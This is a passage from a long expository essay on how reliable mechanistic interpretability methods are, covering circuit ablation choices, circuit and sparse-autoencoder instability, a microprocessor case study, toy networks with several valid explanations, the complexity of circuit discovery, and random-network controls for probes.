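- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

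They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The circuit's description specifies connections as well as heads, but the original test ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness was well over 100 per cent. The circuit alone favoured the right name by a larger margin than the whole model did, so the ablated connections must on balance have been reducing that margin. Ablating at every word position lowered the scores. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages also lowered them, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

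Researchers also choose whether to average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the full model's. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. The original team averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores from the same circuit when they divided first.

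They also found that the average hid large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's lead on those prompts was close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Reporting the spread as well as the average would have shown this with almost no extra work.

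The choice of replacement value raises a different problem, which Miller and colleagues show in a tiny network. They knew how it worked because a program called Tracr had compiled its weights directly from a short algorithm. At each position in a string, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Replacing the connection's activation with the one from another string therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems to be outside the circuit. Setting it to zero destroys the positional information, which makes the connection seem to be inside the circuit.

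Earlier researchers had used three automated methods to find circuits with the first kind of ablation, but scored the results against a reference circuit that assumed the second. The methods therefore appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the matching reference circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Some of the trouble with the names circuit has a similarly simple fix, which is to ablate connections when the circuit is made of connections. But whether to ablate with zeros or averages depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ablating with zeros also removes the information GPT-2 uses to predict that a name comes next, while ablating with averages keeps that information and isolates how GPT-2 chooses between the names.

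### Drawing the prompts again

The original team found its circuit by hand. Newer methods automate the search, so researchers can repeat it a hundred times. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this with EAP-IG, a popular method, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection, or edge, between a model's components, because testing every edge exactly is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and an exact test takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. EAP-IG instead uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. It averages the gradient over several steps between a normal prompt and an altered one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the edge's activations on the two prompts. A researcher averages these estimates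 over all the prompts and keeps the most important edges as the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tried it on three tasks: choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a range of years with a later year. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them further trained to follow instructions. In the main experiment they bootstrapped the prompts, drawing 100 new sets of the same size from the original with repeats allowed, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others dropped out. They found a new circuit for each set. In another experiment they used newly generated datasets.

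They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.67 means they share about 80 per cent of their edges, and an overlap of 0.34 means they share about half. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
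|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Verbs | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
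| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations in the table, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes.

The bootstrap figures may exaggerate the problem. Circuits found on new datasets should vary about as much as those found on bootstrapped datasets of the same size, but they varied much less. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But the circuits for Llama's names task also had far larger errors in the bootstrap experiment than in the experiment with new datasets. In the instruction-tuned model, the error was just as large on the original prompts, so the two experiments probably differ in more than how the prompts were drawn. Even a stable circuit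 is weak evidence of how a model works if it disagrees with the model on two-thirds of the prompts.

More data should reduce some of the instability. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's importance varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its average. For the fast estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Averaging over more prompts removes much of this variation, just as it shrinks the prompt term in the error formula. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation equal to the average gives a standard error of 10 per cent of the average. But the method then has to keep some edges and discard others, and if many edges score close to the cut-off, small errors determine which of them become part of the circuit.

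Using more prompts doesn't determine which settings to choose. For the years task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 0.19. A second gave 10 edges with an error of 0.20, and the reported overlap implies that only three of these were among the 28. A third gave 17 edges, also with an error of 0.20, and four of these were among the 28. Someone who ran only one of these analyses would have had no reason to suspect that the others gave such different circuits.

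The circuits are still far from arbitrary. Varying many settings at once on the years task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Nearly 99 per cent of the edges therefore appeared in no circuit. A handful appeared in more than four-fifths of the circuits, which mostly differed in which of the remaining edges they included.

### Training a sparse autoencoder twice

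A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the seed matters. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

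The features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one autoencoder might correspond to feature 30,000 in the other. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one-to-one, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity between partners. Their measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, and both similarities were at least 0.7.

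By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. Two autoencoders trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Pairing each feature with its most similar counterpart instead gave almost the same result.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, although many were harder to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature's assigned partner was active on fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder could easily have missed the legal feature.

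Training with more seeds finds some of the features that a single run misses. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders with different seeds and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run had no match in the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

These percentages also depend on how the autoencoder is designed and trained. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with autoencoder size. An older design shared more features between seeds than the newer TopK design that Paulo and Belrose mainly used. Earlier studies with smaller autoencoders had reported more than 90 per cent overlap in GPT-2.

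A shared seed can also make features match across autoencoders. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

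Some researchers have tried to make the features more stable. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders with different seeds and forced their features to align, which improved the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues (2025) presented as a stable method for image models. Stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that the features are the ones the network uses, since researchers could also get identical features by all using the same seed.

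Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its methods find the same mechanisms from run to run. They cite Paulo and Belrose as evidence that features depend on the training data, but Paulo and Belrose used identical data in every run. The mistake understates the problem, because researchers could address a dependence on data by agreeing on a standard dataset. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many solutions that a run can reach. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of what the network "truly" uses.

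### One model is one case

So far, the network has stayed the same. If the claim is about language models in general, a million prompts given to GPT-2 small are still one case. Suppose a finding holds in one network, and we ask what share of similar networks might lack it. With 95 per cent confidence, all we can say is that the share is below 95 per cent. If the finding holds in nine independently trained networks out of nine, the limit falls to 28 per cent:

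$$1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.28$$

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the "same" circuit in another network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways a finding may carry over. Components in two networks may do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, lie at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to a similar region in the space of possible weights. A finding can carry over in one of these ways but not the others.

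Trott tried the scheme on previous-token heads, the kind that Haklay and colleagues had re-examined in Pythia-160M. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds for each size. He gave each of the 36 models the same ten stories at 16 stages of training and measured each head's attention to the preceding token.

The heads appeared at a similar point in training in all the models, after about 1,000 steps or two billion tokens. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The shared timing is better evidence of consistency than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise once will be strongly correlated. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads attended more closely to the preceding token.

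The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A finding of "a previous-token head in layer 3" might therefore fail to replicate in a model that differed only in its seed, while "a previous-token head that forms at around two billion tokens" would probably replicate.

Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings carry over anywhere, they should for a simple head in closely related models. He measured only where the heads attended, not what the models used them for. All 36 models also share a basic design and the same training data, so we can learn little from them about Llama, for example. The names circuit gives some reason for caution. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly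 affected the answer, but not all of these attended to the two names.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools could analyse each new model from scratch, so nobody would need to generalise. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the models resemble each other. But the objection is a good one for someone who has to check one particular model, provided the tools give a reliable answer for it.

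Trott acknowledges that most developers release neither extra seeds nor intermediate checkpoints, and recommends the open Pythia and OLMo 2 models. So the models that are convenient for measuring variation are not the ones most people use.

### Choosing between stable answers

Error bars, resampling and several seeds would help with most of these problems. If a paper reported how often each edge survives resampling, or which features recur under other seeds, readers would know which details not to rely on. They would still not know whether the stable details are right. For verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, the method found similar circuits on new datasets, with an overlap of 0.80, but these circuits disagreed with the full model on 77 per cent of prompts.

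Two different circuits can both be adequate and equally stable. In Miller and colleagues' compiled network, replacing activations with those from other strings always leaves the positional connection out of the circuit, while replacing them with zeros always includes it. Resampling the strings would give tight error bars around both circuits. Choosing between them requires deciding whether tracking position is part of the task.

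This choice is harder for the names circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues also built a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that make the right answer less likely, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit.

The team distinguished the two circuits with a different experiment, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether circuit and model still behaved alike. Without the name movers, the model can use its backup heads, but the smaller circuit has none, so its performance collapses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such richer questions wherever any one of several pathways in a network is enough to produce a behaviour.

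The full circuit passed when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. Some of these sets opened a gap of 3.09 points between circuit and model, almost as large as the model's original lead of 3.56. Most of them mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not explain them.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that GPT-2 relies on detecting repeated names, but much weaker evidence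 for these particular 26 heads, because any other circuit that detected repetition would lead to the same prediction.

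## Complete records of a microprocessor and of tiny networks

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 picks out a name, so researchers who propose a circuit for it have no correct answer to compare it with. Two kinds of system avoid this problem. Engineers understand old microprocessors completely, so a researcher can analyse one as if its workings were unknown and then check the result. Some neural networks are so small that a researcher can list every possible circuit and count how many pass the usual test. In both kinds of system, researchers can record everything without noise and repeat any experiment exactly.

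### A chip with three behaviours

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram is accurate enough to run old video games. It tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of recording.

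Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working joystick, so each behaviour was just a game starting up.

They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Undergraduates learn this in computer architecture courses. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead someone towards such a description.

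### Transistors that only one game needs

In one experiment, the researchers damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

The 186 transistors in the second row look like a discovery. For example, breaking one of them stops Donkey Kong but leaves Space Invaders and Pitfall still running, so one might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. The evidence is causal, and because the simulation has no randomness, anyone who repeats the experiment will find the same 186.

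Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a digit when a sum exceeds 255, the largest number that fits in one of the chip's registers. If Donkey Kong adds 200 and 100 while starting up, and the other two games add only small numbers, breaking the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. But the transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong, and Space Invaders might use it a minute later.

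Replication on new data would help a little here. With fifty games instead of three, many of the 186 transistors would turn out to matter to several games, and the label "Donkey Kong transistor" would be much less appealing. But a longer table of which transistors stop which games still wouldn't show that any of them carries a digit. Forcing each transistor off instead of on might also change the table, just as the choice between zeros and averages changes which connections belong to a circuit.

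### Brightness, rhythms and clocks

The other analyses gave similarly tidy results. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, the kind of curve neuroscientists use to describe what a neuron responds to. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples in the paper was directly involved in setting it. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game, which also differed in brightness. A probe can mislead in the same way, by picking up activity that correlates with a property but isn't directly involved in producing it.

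Averaging activity over small regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled those of a brain. Some neuroscientists take such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute and communicate. In the chip, they were by-products of the computation, and their frequencies revealed little about how information moved.

Granger causality was more informative. This method checks whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong it also showed communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher without the chip's design would have had no obvious way to tell which results were correct.

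Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that distinguishes reading memory from writing to it. The method therefore found real signals, but the researchers chose the number of patterns by hand, settling on six because it gave the most interpretable results. They also identified the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and someone studying an unfamiliar machine wouldn't have such a list.

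### Whether the chip is a fair test

One objection is that engineers designed the chip, so there is no reason to expect methods for studying brains or trained networks to work on it. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be careful about generalising from processors to brains, which evolved, do far more in parallel, and have neurons with vastly more inputs than a transistor. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, fewer modules and no randomness. If a method fails on the chip, its users should explain why they expect it to work on a brain.

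I find this reply convincing for the recordings and less so for the damaged transistors. A game's instructions are in its program, which the processor reads from memory. The same processor runs all three games, so the search for a transistor specific to one of them could not have succeeded. A trained network's weights contain both the general machinery and whatever the network has learned about a particular task, so a specialised component could exist, as the car detector in InceptionV1 seems to. The chip experiment therefore gives us little reason to doubt that networks have specialised parts, but it does weaken any claim of specialisation that rests only on removing a part and seeing which of three tasks fails, because a part with a general function can produce the same result.

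Another objection is that better methods would have succeeded. Jonas and Kording largely accept this, saying that their methods were classic and that newer ones might do better. They would also have learned more from damaging transistors while controlling which instructions the chip was executing. For example, a researcher could make the chip repeat a single addition, then change the numbers. The researcher would soon identify any transistor that mattered only for sums with a carried digit. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, since the researcher could then have searched for one.

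These suggestions call for new experiments and better hypotheses, and longer recordings of the same three games would not replace them. They also show that the study is a limited test of full access, because Jonas and Kording had a complete record and could break any transistor but had almost no control over the chip's input. Interpretability researchers do have that control. The team that studied the names circuit could test a prediction about how GPT-2 works by writing a sentence that repeated Mary's name. The study is good evidence that full observation is insufficient, but it leaves open how much a researcher could learn by also controlling the input. Jonas and Kording also did not run the better experiments they suggested, so they did not show that those experiments would work.

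### Counting the explanations that fit

An explanation of how a network does something has two parts, an algorithm and the place in the network where the algorithm runs. Many researchers start with the place, finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then working out what its components do. In a large model they can't test every candidate circuit, so they have to use shortcuts. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have 2<sup>144</sup> subsets, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>. In a network with twelve components, a laptop can test all 4,096 subsets.

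Researchers have searched very small networks exhaustively in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for random networks. Many incompatible circuits remained when the researchers accepted only those that were faithful and had no unnecessary parts. Sampling error can't explain this kind of result if the search also covers every input, which is easy in a small network. A network with two binary inputs, for example, has only four cases to try.

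An appendix to the paper works through a network small enough to check by hand. It is a precise version of the earlier example of components A and B. The input X is either 0 or 1. A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The four possible circuits are neither component, A alone, B alone, and both. To test a circuit in the usual way, we set every component outside it to 0 and check whether the output is still right. The circuit {A} passes because Y then equals A, which equals X. The circuit {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because nothing is set to 0. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0 and so is wrong whenever X is 1.

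More data cannot separate the three circuits that pass, because X = 0 and X = 1 are the only inputs there are.

Scientists often break a tie between explanations by choosing the simplest. Here, that eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}, which are equally small. Swapping the labels A and B would change nothing about the network, so no rule that treats the two components alike can choose between them.

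We can settle the matter by intervening. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it predicts that nothing will happen and that the output will be 0. Forcing B to 1 exposes {A} in the same way. The table gives the output of the network and the prediction of each circuit:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
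| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in every column. The preference for small circuits had thrown out the one circuit that answers all four questions.

The interventions also show what the output unit does. On its own, the three-unit network only ever produces A = B = 0 or A = B = 1. Four rules fit those two cases: "A or B", "A and B", "copy A" and "copy B". These rules give different outputs only when A and B differ, which never happens without an intervention. Forcing A to 1 while B is 0 gives an output of 1, which rules out "A and B" and "copy B". Forcing B to 1 while A is 0 rules out "copy A". These two interventions leave "A or B" as the only possible rule, and they also reduce the three circuits that passed the usual test to one.

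### What makes an explanation unique

Whether a task is identifiable, in the sense of the risk formula given earlier, depends on the network and on the researcher's choices of which questions to ask, which explanations to allow, how to measure errors and which differences between explanations to ignore. The same network can therefore appear in both identifiable and non-identifiable tasks. For example, three circuits tie for the lowest error when only the first two columns of the table are used, but a single circuit is best when all four are used.

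The average error also shows how much the circuits differ. Suppose we ask what the network does in five cases, equally often: with no intervention, with A forced to 0, with A forced to 1, with B forced to 0, and with B forced to 1. If X is 0 half the time, {A} and {B} each give the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time and {A, B} never does, although all three had an error of zero under the usual test.

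Removing questions that an explanation must answer correctly can't reduce the number of explanations that fit. Narrowing the claim to "what the network does on ordinary inputs" removes questions, so the claim becomes easier to satisfy, but at least as many explanations fit as before.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that many predictors can fit the same data. It mainly affects probes and other methods that predict something from activations, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer predictors, for instance by requiring a simple probe. Overdetermination means that several parts of a network, like A and B, are each enough to cause the behaviour. It mainly affects ablations and circuits, and the remedy is to try more informative interventions.

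Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and try to discover it. They can reasonably say that the example doesn't threaten this belief, since anyone who reads the weights can see that the output unit computes "A or B". Full access to the weights does provide the answer, because they determine how the network would respond to every possible intervention. But a researcher who runs only the usual test and reports {A} hasn't used that information. Even researchers who are sure that a true algorithm exists need evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

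Other researchers care only whether an explanation is useful, so a tie may be harmless to them. If we want to predict the output on ordinary inputs, {A} and {B} are equally good. If we want to stop the network from ever outputting 1, {A} would mislead us, because B can still produce a 1 after we disable A. Until an experiment separates the two explanations, it would be accurate to report that either pathway is enough and that the evidence fits both.

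### Choosing interventions in a large network

The two-pathway network is easy to analyze because we know where the pathways are and how to intervene on them. To see how much this matters, suppose ten components copy X instead of two, and the output is 1 if any of them is 1. Then all 1,023 circuits that contain at least one of these components pass the usual test.

Suppose we force each component to 0 in turn and check whether each circuit still behaves like the network. This eliminates only the ten circuits that contain a single component, because every other circuit still has a working copy. That leaves 1,013 circuits. If we instead force each component to 1 in turn, any circuit that leaves out a component fails the test for that component when X is 0, so only the circuit with all ten components survives. Both experiments use ten interventions, but only the second narrows the candidates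 to one, and repeating the first would not eliminate any more circuits.

A language model allows far more possible interventions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and each head's output is a long list of numbers that a researcher could change in countless ways. A redundant pathway may also be active only in some circumstances. The backup heads in the names circuit mostly took over when the team removed the name movers, so an experiment that left the name movers in place could easily have missed the backup heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions in such networks as an open problem.

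One common approach takes the replacement values from the network itself. Setting A to 1 is the same as copying A's activation from a run in which X was 1, so it is a form of activation patching. Researchers can make many such swaps and measure how often their explanation predicts the result correctly, which is called interchange-intervention accuracy. This score distinguishes the circuits in the small example, which the usual test fails to do.

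But two incompatible explanations can both score highly. Researchers first have to decide which patterns of activation correspond to which variables in their explanation. If they allow very flexible correspondences, they can get a high score even when the network doesn't work as the explanation claims. Testing many more interventions also takes more data, because researchers have to estimate the result of each one well enough to compare the explanations.

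All of these interventions require full access. The small networks therefore support part of the reassuring view, provided that researchers use that access to ask new questions rather than collect more answers to the old one.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Researchers who have decided what a circuit should do still have to find one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how much computation this takes when every weight is available. They asked whether a multi-layer perceptron, a basic kind of network, contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network. One version of the problem requires the outputs to match on a single input, and the other requires this for every possible input.

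They proved that both versions are NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

One of their proofs starts from a well-known hard problem. Given a list of who is friends with whom, we want to know whether some group of a certain size are all friends with one another. Among 100 people there are about 17 trillion groups of ten, and nobody knows a method that avoids a prohibitive search in every case as the numbers grow. Adolfi and colleagues turn the list into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. They set the weights so that a sufficient circuit of a certain size exists exactly when the group of friends does. For k friends, the size is

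$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

which is 57 neurons for ten friends. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find groups of friends.

The problem remains hard even if we limit the number of inputs, the size of the weights or the size of the circuit. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that being able to observe and change everything in a network does not by itself make questions about it efficient to answer.

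These results concern the worst case, and the proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode a difficult puzzle. Networks trained on language or images may have regularities that make the search much easier. The proofs also concern the smallest sufficient circuit. A researcher might be content with one twice that size, and these particular theorems do not rule out finding one quickly. Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for methods that use knowledge of a network's structure or that work only for restricted designs.

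They continued this work in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Without such guarantees, researchers depend on shortcuts like the one whose circuits for GPT-2 and Llama changed with its settings. A shortcut may well find a circuit that passes the usual test, and the network with ten copies of X has 1,023 such circuits.

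## Probes and features found in random networks

A researcher can list every candidate circuit in a network with two components and see which ones fit. Nobody can do this for a language model, but researchers can easily randomise a model's weights and rerun the same analysis. For several well-known kinds of finding, this control changed what the result meant, even though the original numbers were correct.

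### A map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. They tested this by trying to extract a literal map. They compiled the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and made separate lists for the United States and New York City. They ran each name through a model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude. Then they tested the probe on names it had not been trained on.

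They scored the predictions with R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe no better than guessing the average. With Llama-2-70B, R² was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. An R² of 0.91 means the typical error was about 30 per cent of the error from guessing the average. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did hardly any better, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the models represent location linearly.

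"Language Models Represent Space and Time" measured how well a weighted sum of activations predicts coordinates. It claimed that language models learn linear representations of space (and of time, tested the same way) and have "basic ingredients of a world model". The paper acknowledged a gap between the measurement and the claim, since a high score does not show that the model uses the coordinates.

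Gurnee and Tegmark also described how a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't contain. If the model has a separate feature for each country, a probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre and place every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For Llama-2-70B, this share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, compared with 0.5 for random predictions. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence that the model had learned the features itself.

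### The same probe on a hundred random networks

All of those checks used trained models. In an appendix, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the world experiment on Pythia-160M and adds random networks for comparison. A language model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training, and then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers called transformer blocks. To make the random networks, the paper keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the weights of the blocks, repeating this a hundred times.

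The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, but the difference became clear only in the final layers, where the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

As originally claimed, a linear probe can read coordinates from the trained model. The final layers also contain more linearly readable geography than they would if the blocks were random. But in this model, a probe can get most of its score from the embeddings, before the first block, so that much of the score isn't evidence that the model works out locations in its layers. The model still learned the information in the embeddings, presumably because the names of nearby places tend to appear in the same texts. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work that recovered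 rough coordinates from word embeddings.

The random blocks are also a weaker control than they seem, because they destroy some of the information in the embeddings. If the trained blocks simply passed the embeddings along unchanged, the trained network would still score 0.45 at the last layer, compared with 0.38 for the control. To show that the trained blocks add geographical information, a researcher also has to compare the last layer with the embeddings.

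The re-examination used a much smaller model than the main results it questions. Llama-2-70B has more than 400 times as many weights as Pythia-160M, and its R² of 0.91 is about twice what Pythia's embeddings give. The appendix also averages the activations over all the tokens of a name, while Gurnee and Tegmark used only the last token. At the embedding stage, the last token of "Caspian Sea" contains information only about "Sea". The embeddings would therefore probably score much lower in the original design, and the blocks would have to move information about the rest of the name to the last position.

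### How much the spelling gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran a cruder control without a network, training a predictor on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each place name. It reached an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. Some of the names nearly contain the answer, because about a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark had rearranged into forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County".

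For the world map, the probe on Llama-2-70B still recovered most of what the spelling had missed:

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.77$$

For New York City, predictions from spelling alone scored 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The probe on the largest Llama scored 0.36, within that interval, and the one on the smallest scored 0.22. Gurnee and Tegmark had noticed the larger model's better score and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that a larger model may just make better use of the borough names and numbers that appear in the names of schools and housing projects. When the original probes had to locate places in a borough left out of training, they did only a little better than chance.

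Before questioning the New York result, Garg reran one of the probes and got an R² of 0.218, against the published 0.219. The measurement was correct, and further exact reruns would have confirmed it.

The world result is the best evidence for the original claim, since spelling can't account for it. A better predictor than Garg's might score higher from spelling alone, so 0.61 is a minimum. Garg's control also doesn't show how much of the remaining score comes from Llama's embeddings and how much from its later layers. Separating the two would require a random-network control on Llama itself.

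### Film reviews and parts of speech

The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also tests two common uses of probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. In the first, linear probes classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, using activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. The controls were 100 copies of BERT with newly randomised weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer.

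A random network can do well here because it gives each word a random list of numbers but uses the same list every time the word appears. Averaging these lists over a sentence gives a rough record of which words are in it. If "awful" appears mostly in unfavourable reviews, a probe can learn this from its training examples, even though the network it reads from has learned nothing about film reviews.

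BERT may still represent sentiment better than a random network does. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences could miss a modest advantage, because the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for a probe that is right 75 per cent of the time. More reviews would reduce that error, and they are easy to get.

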